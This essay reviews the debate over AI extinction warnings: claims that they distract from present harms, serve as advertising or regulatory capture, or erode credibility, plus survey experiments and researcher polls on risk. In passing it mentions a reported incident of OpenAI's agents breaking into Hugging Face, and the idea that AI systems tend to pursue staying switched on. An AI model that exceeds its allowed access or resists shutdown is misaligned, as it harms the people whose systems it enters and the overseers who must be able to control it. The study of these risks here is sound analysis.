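Some of the four versions can be true while others are false. Voters may worry about discrimination as much as ever while a committee spends its hearings on superintelligence. Researchers therefore cannot use an experiment on readers to show that warnings never distract legislators, or a committee's schedule to show what voters care about.

Even within one version, the same numbers can seem to support both sides. In this example with invented figures, a newspaper's coverage changes as follows after a wave of extinction warnings.

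| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories on present harms | 100 | 130 |
| Stories on extinction | 10 | 50 |
| Present harms as a share of both | 91% | 72% |

A defender of the warnings can correctly say that coverage of present harms grew by 30%, and a critic can correctly say that its share fell by 19 percentage points. Neither figure shows what effect the warnings had, because that depends on how many stories about present harms the newspaper would have run without them. If it would have run 150, because AI was spreading into schools and offices anyway, the warnings led to 20 fewer stories. If it would have run only 115, they led to 15 more.

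The claim that warnings distract from present harms would be weaker if, after a surge of warnings, those harms received at least as much attention as they would have without it. In an experiment, researchers can measure attention without warnings by showing some people none, but researchers who count newspaper stories have to estimate it.

### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies it to Coxon and Hubinger. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that such warnings help advertise AI to investors and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and AI is extremely expensive to build. On this account, investors will pay that much only for the most powerful technology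 in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could wipe out humanity. Customers likewise infer that if "AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a statement can be both a sincere alarm and an advertisement. Jacobin doesn't doubt the researchers' good faith either, and Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, treats marketing hype as a by-product of sincere warnings. The hype claim therefore has two versions, one that companies issue warnings in order to sell their products, and another that warnings help sell those products regardless of the speaker's intent.

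Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the best reply to the claim that executives issue these warnings for commercial gain: people gave the same warning when they had nothing to sell or a lot to lose. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton quit Google before he began campaigning.

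This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear as marketing. But marketing may still influence when an executive speaks and how dramatically, since someone who has believed a thing for thirteen years can also notice that it appeals to investors.

Alexander's evidence about whether the warnings are sincere does not address the claim that they work as advertising regardless of intent. That claim would be weaker if investors and customers pulled back after hearing warnings, and there is a little evidence that some did. Lennard, a critic of the companies, notes that AI shares fell during the September wave. But shares move for many reasons, and investors could have worried about a slowdown while still being impressed by the technology. Lennard also points out that the same people probably profit from both AI and spending on AI safety, so a fall in one kind of revenue may not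 hurt them much.

Serazio's own description of AI as "deeply unpopular" raises another difficulty for the claim, because a message that excites investors may put off the public, whose support a company also needs. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Companies' lobbying and their statements to investors should be better evidence about the claim than a week of share prices.

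*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone, since a self-interested warning can still be true.

### Rules that favor large companies

The capture claim depends on regulation being a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. In another invented example, a mandatory audit costs $5 million, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion but half of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million. If executives frighten lawmakers into requiring such audits, the startup may close, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

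Critics saw a commercial motive for the warnings early on. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* points out that published research covered almost everything involved in building ChatGPT, so competitors could copy it. A company whose product can be copied has reason to want some other barrier to competition.

Sacks made the argument most directly after November 30, 2026, when Amodei proposed measures for Congress to consider. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists among them compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because it imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".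 He thought it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are now adopting.

Sacks and Nature can't both be right about how doomsday talk affects regulation. Nature feared that it would weaken the case for regulation, and Sacks fears that it will lead to too much. A company could in theory want rules that are strict enough to stop a startup but too weak to trouble the company itself. But critics who make both accusations should say which rules they have in mind.

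Lawmakers can respond to this objection by exempting small companies. The California bill that Newsom vetoed focused on the largest models, and he objected partly because it overlooked smaller ones. Such a law puts the cost on the companies that Sacks says would benefit. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. The more of these models a law covers, the stronger Sacks's objection becomes. Whether a law favors large companies therefore depends more on its details than on who asked for it.

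Amodei evidently favored coordination before he had his own company to protect. Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that a coalition of laboratories might avert an arms race and eventually work with an international body modeled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

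A company trying to capture its regulators should support laws that hurt smaller competitors and oppose laws that bind only the largest developers. Supporting a strict law that exempts startups therefore counts against the claim of capture. So does warning of extinction and then fighting every bill, though that suggests the warnings were for show. By December 2, 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law that a company could capture.

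Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit in which customers allege that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers.

### Crying wolf

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) argues that technology leaders have raised one alarm after another, that none of the disasters happened, and that citizens "no longer know what to believe". If so, people may ignore a later warning that is justified. Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the AI industry makes someone a less reliable commentator because most of the industry's predictions have been wrong.

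Some of Jones's examples support the point less well than others. In 2004 Bill Gates promised the end of spam within two years, Musk once promised a man on Mars within ten years, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse. These boasts give a reason to distrust the industry's optimism at least as much as its fears, and they have no bearing on Hinton or Bengio.

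An extinction warning is also hard to discredit by waiting. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, spread evenly over the decade, there would still be about a 97% chance of getting through the first three years. Three quiet years would therefore not count as a failed prediction.

The credibility claim is about audiences, who may not see it that way. Serazio begins his article with an alarming new model, worried researchers and demands for a moratorium, and then reveals that he is describing March 2023. The pause letter never said that disaster would come by 2026, but a reader who remembers the alarm, and remembers that the companies carried on and nobody died, may well conclude that the alarm was false. People who give warnings can reduce this risk by stating probabilities and dates, although listeners can easily mistake "might" for "will".

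The claim would be wrong if people who remembered earlier warnings trusted new ones just as much. The response in September 2026 showed at least that the public was still paying attention. A copy of Hubinger's post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) shows 37.2 million views, and Ball was puzzled that such familiar claims had made such an impact. But views measure only attention, and many of those readers may have thought that Hubinger was talking nonsense.

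The complaint that warnings distract people is in some tension with the credibility claim, which predicts that people will take less and less notice of warnings. Warnings can distract only people who notice them. Each claim could be true of a different audience, or of the same audience in different years. But a survey showing that the public is unconcerned by extinction warnings would support the credibility claim and make distraction harder to believe.

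### Whether early warnings started the race

Some critics accuse people who warned about superintelligence of helping to create the industry they now fear. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also thinks AI poses many real risks, says a decade of "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He thinks investors put in billions more every time someone says AI will kill everyone, but he gives no figures to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of better products.

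The founding of OpenAI is stronger evidence. Jacobin notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for starting the company in 2015, and that Musk, one of its early investors, was warning that AI could cause human extinction. People who worry about AI have also made the accusation. One commenter on Akash's Effective Altruism Forum thread *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI’s latest post* wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race" and that ChatGPT had attracted billions to research on making AI more capable.

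The argument that the warnings backfired is strongest if the founders were sincere, unlike the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products. Each company they started to build AGI carefully, Anthropic included, gave the others a reason to hurry.

Fear of extinction helped to create OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, so Swoboda and colleagues' point that ChatGPT brought in the investment is less useful here. A better defense of the early warnings is that Google already owned DeepMind and might have reached the same stage without a rival. If Google or anyone else would have released a comparable chatbot within a year or so, the money would have arrived anyway and the warnings made little difference. If OpenAI brought the investment forward by many years, the people whose fears helped to start the company bear some responsibility for the race.

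## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

The claim that warnings distract ordinary readers from present harms is the easiest of the critics' complaints to test. Researchers usually use a survey experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the texts.

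### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran one experiment on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, another on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and a third on 4,800 Americans in June.

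Participants were split into four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

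In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the second, they rated how likely these were within ten years and how significant the impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The extinction headlines did what a warning should do. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 point higher than the control group in the first experiment, and 0.25 point higher in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people, the same readers should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences:

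| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few were bound to look true by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only one effect on worry about present harms was still clearly significant. Extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about those harms, by 0.18.

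Critics could fairly point to the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, a fall of 0.42 point. After the correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051 against 0.05). The third experiment was larger and is the better evidence of the two, and it found a small rise instead. However, a simple average of the results is still a fall of about 0.15 point.

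The article does not report the smallest effect its experiments could detect, but its figures imply one. On the ten-point scales, the third experiment had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a true change of 0.4 point, and its results fit anything from a fall of about 0.2 point to a rise of about 0.4. That is fairly imprecise, since the headlines' intended effect, on beliefs about AI's capability of causing catastrophe, was only 0.31 point on the same kind of scale and did not survive the correction either. A large distraction effect is very unlikely, but one half the size of the intended effect could have gone undetected.

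In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be strange if they were picturing the end of humanity, so many may not have taken that possibility literally.

People who worry about extinction welcomed the paper. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but objected that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Her wording makes it unlikely that she wanted to help the people who issue warnings. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

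### From one sitting to months of coverage

The result is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop people from caring about discrimination or job losses. It is weaker evidence about how people would spend limited time or money, because participants could rate every danger highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank AI's effects and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings.

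Hoes and Gilardi's questionnaire also reminded every participant of present harms a few minutes after the headlines, so the study could not have detected a loss of interest caused by a lack of coverage. Outside an experiment, a reader might lose interest in biased hiring software simply because no newspaper had mentioned it for months.

Months of coverage would not necessarily multiply the effect of five headlines, because repetition does not always add up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with chatbots, found that eight weeks of subtle persuasion moved people's attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while a single open conversation moved them by 21. People may also read a text closely when a researcher pays them to, but barely notice it in a news feed. The chatbots were not warning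 about AI, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason to expect that ordinary coverage has less effect than an experiment suggests, at least per story.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals. It adds that the finding leaves open how warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

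Another experiment bears on Gebru and colleagues' worry that readers will blame the software instead of its maker. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles described the systems in human terms ("how they think") and half avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, including how responsible they held developers for harm.

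Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply. The answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also seemed to lose confidence that testing could make AI safe, though Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of the drop. Readers assigned developers about as much responsibility as before. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the central fear in most extinction warnings.

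So the packet made people think worse of AI in general but didn't clearly persuade them of the specific danger. The result also doesn't support the worry that frightening articles make readers hold companies less responsible. But the packet mixed extinction with other harms, and Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence about extinction warnings than Hoes and Gilardi's.

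### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

An hour-long event with Nate Soares exposed people to more argument than five headlines could. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI could. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous questionnaire before and after.

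*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Audience members estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The change in the median overstates the shift in opinion because people chose from seven bands, so the median could jump 20 points when a few of them moved up one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

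Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93%, and it rose to 96%. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The people who moved most were those who had heard least about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
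|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the others. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of Kestin's counterarguments, but the 20% figure represents only two people out of ten, which is too few to support a theory.

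The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI would kill everyone, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey (which did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded). Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from sitting in a sympathetic crowd or guessing what the organizers hoped to see. Half the audience is missing from the comparison, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second questionnaire, the shift looks larger than it was. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges most of these problems.

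The event therefore shows that MIRI's argument can persuade some interested newcomers when one of its best advocates delivers it in person, but it can't show how the same hour-long session would affect people who would never have come.

### Company heads as messengers

People may also respond differently to MIRI's argument when the speaker runs an AI company. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which the consultancy played scripts to conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

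In the first script, Engagious told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face came out, so Engagious replaced the appeal to the three executives with that story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Dangers that earlier groups had treated as fearmongering now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

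Between the rounds, Engagious also changed the script to admit that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanizing. Participants weren't randomly assigned to scripts. The result suggests that an incident persuades people better than an executive's opinion, but the second script dropped the executives and added the incident at the same time, so the effects of those two changes can't be separated. To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers would have to have a scientist, a company head and a politician deliver the same message, and randomly assign listeners to each.

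In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, a policy may lose very little support even if a warning fails to convince people of the danger, which makes the messenger seem less important.

An even larger gap in this research is how long the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all took their last measurements in the same session as the warning, so their data can't distinguish a fright that fades within days from a lasting change of mind.

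### Belief and action

An extinction warning can raise people's estimate of the danger without getting them to act. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment on 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford, that measured aspects of both. Three groups each read a different article on catastrophic AI risk: one frightening, one hopeful about solutions, and one that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

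The frightening article raised the sense of risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article. Average support for a federal agency to regulate AI was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three articles on that question could be due to chance. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the subject or talk about it. Johanna cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that because it used only one article for each emotion, something other than the emotion could explain the differences.

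Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached a much more negative conclusion about extinction messages. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

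Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, and finally existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, so a theme's score can depend heavily on three sentences.

This method ranks messages against one another but can't measure how many people any of them would persuade. Even if all 18 were powerful, one would still come last. Participants also didn't sign or send anything, so the results show only their opinions about what would persuade them. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to be careful with such opinions. People in those groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought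 it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want the public to demand regulation. They have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to play down extinction, which they consider a real danger. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and conclude that people like themselves are unusual. They attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death, their weak grasp of exponential growth, and the fact that nothing in ordinary experience resembles an AI takeover. These explanations are plausible, but ranking messages does not test them.

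A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break that figure down by harm, so it is unclear whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

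The founder sees the same pattern in public activism. About 300 people attended the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest to that point, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because marching takes much more effort than signing a petition.

Johanna found that a frightening article about AI catastrophe made people a little keener to engage, whereas extinction warnings ranked at or near the bottom in the other two studies. These results are compatible because Johanna compared the article with no article, while the other studies compared extinction with other dangers. An extinction warning may well move more people than no warning, but fewer than a warning about their electricity bill. The rankings also depend on which messages are tested. Jobs came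 first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in the British one.

Concern does not reliably predict action. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), research by Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, but environmental damage ranked highest on the lab's index of willingness to act. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people are more easily angered by a company that wants to build near their homes than by a machine that does not exist yet.

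For campaigners, this creates a version of the distraction problem that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect. Participants in those experiments lost little or no concern about present harms, but a campaigner who uses one minute of a voter's attention to talk about extinction loses the chance to raise something more likely to make that voter act. Politicians may respond differently. According to the same LessWrong post that recommends dropping extinction from public campaigns, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

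## Surveys of AI researchers

Extinction warnings are more credible if most AI researchers agree with them. Many apparently agree that development is moving too fast. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

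Someone can favor a slowdown without expecting extinction, perhaps out of concern for jobs or security. People can also mean different things by "slowing". Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces: "never", "Eventually, but not soon", "Soon, but not as fast as possible" and "as fast as possible". People who chose either of the middle two might tell another pollster that they wanted to slow down, though they would disagree about what to do next.

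Expert panels have also taken the danger seriously. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by priority. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one that deadly could happen. Experts' estimates may therefore depend as much on how fast they expect AI to improve and how they expect governments to react as on how dangerous they think the technology is.

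### The 2023 survey of conference authors

The best-known figure, a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, comes from a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and offered them $50 to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

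Each respondent answered one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The first group estimated how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second considered only such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third only those within the next 100 years. The median estimates were 5%, 10% and 5%, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey.

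The estimate for a catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI was double the estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI in general. It should not have been higher, because the general category includes the narrower one. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Since the groups were random, the wording probably made the difference, perhaps because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The estimates should be treated as rough, given how much they changed when the question was narrowed.

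A median also hides how much people disagree. If nine researchers all answer 5%, the median is 5%. If they answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 20, 30, 50 and 80%, the median is still 5%, even though four of them put the risk at 20% or more and four put it at 1% or less. The real answers looked more like the second set. Kestin and Soares note that the 1,321 people who answered the first version of the question gave a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, so some must have given very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

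Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from machines that surpass humans were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

People often report the results as if they were about extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, cites the mean answer to the 100-year version of the question, 14.4%, as "extinction risk". AI Impacts warns against this, because the question also covered permanent disempowerment and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. The answers therefore don't measure how likely researchers think human extinction is.

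### Who answers, and what a small number means

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), received an invitation to the survey in 2023 and declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If many skeptics also declined, the survey exaggerated the field's concern.

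AI Impacts has a good reply to the opposite suspicion, that worried people were more likely to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This does not address people like Dietterich, but a rough calculation does. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though it doubts the figure is that high. That would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them had answered zero, the median for the whole group would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which was also 5%. This assumes that the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, which nobody can fully check. Women, for instance, were about a third less likely than average to respond, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions.

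The choice of whom to invite can matter much more. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos defending those ideas, and then polled them. The commenter thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and many of them were junior AI professionals with views common in the safety community. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on research-related tests were mostly accurate. This supports their judgment about progress, but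 predicting test scores a year ahead is very different from predicting extinction.

A broad sample has the opposite problem, because most AI researchers don't study catastrophic risk. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This idea, which Russell's coffee robot illustrates, is that systems with very different goals will tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

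Field concluded that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. If ignorance causes the lack of concern, this could change many minds. But some researchers may not know the concepts because they find the subject implausible and so have little reason to learn them. The survey can't distinguish these explanations; that would require teaching the concepts to randomly chosen researchers and then asking for their estimates again.

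The small probabilities people give may also not reflect what they believe. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in the ordinary way.

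If AI researchers reacted like the participants in Karger's experiment, the 5% median would mean very little. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. The second point is stronger, because careful thought should correct a slip with percentages. Still, until someone repeats Karger's experiment on AI researchers, the 5% is better evidence that they don't dismiss the danger than that they can estimate it accurately.

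### What worries researchers most

Researchers who think AI could cause human extinction may still worry more about something else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. They sorted the open-ended answers by hand into about 50 categories, sometimes putting one answer in several.

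| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

O'Donovan's team presents the result as a corrective to the attention given to extinction. In a UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers, "Our survey suggests not".

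That answer is too strong, because the question let people name only one worry and did not measure how many had others. Only 4.5% of researchers named bias, for example, but that does not mean the other 95.5% were unconcerned about it. The categories also separated existential risk from four related fears: "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment". Adding all four would raise the total to about 12% at most. Bias, privacy and inequality, which critics of extinction warnings often want to prioritize, were each named only slightly more often than existential risk.

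But even 12% is a small minority. If most researchers really believed in a 5% chance of human extinction, more of them would probably name it first. They may have had something milder than extinction in mind when they gave that figure, or they may worry more about what they can already see. In the same survey, only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

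Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The skeptics were five times as likely as the believers to worry about hype. But the believers were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not lead everyone to support a pause.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey for asking researchers to predict the future, and AI Impacts in turn criticizes the response rate of their survey. O'Donovan's team reports a rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only those whose answers the team used. Both rates are well below the 15% who answered in 2023, and O'Donovan's team offered no payment. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. The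 answers were also given two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some researchers' main worry may have changed.

### Where the arguments part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of expert disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview program, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into five kinds of premises: present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, values and definitions. The models also filled in premises that guests had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196.

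Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. For conclusions about jobs, 37% did. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else. If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the two columns below would match.

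| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. The camps therefore disagree mainly about what AI will do and why, and much less about its present state or what would be good for humanity.

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose p(doom) is 99.9%, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep up with AI. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside it and well-behaved AIs helping to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that no safety guarantee will hold for self-modifying systems, and that an existential failure would leave no second chance. Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It,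 Everyone Dies* disagreed over much the same question.

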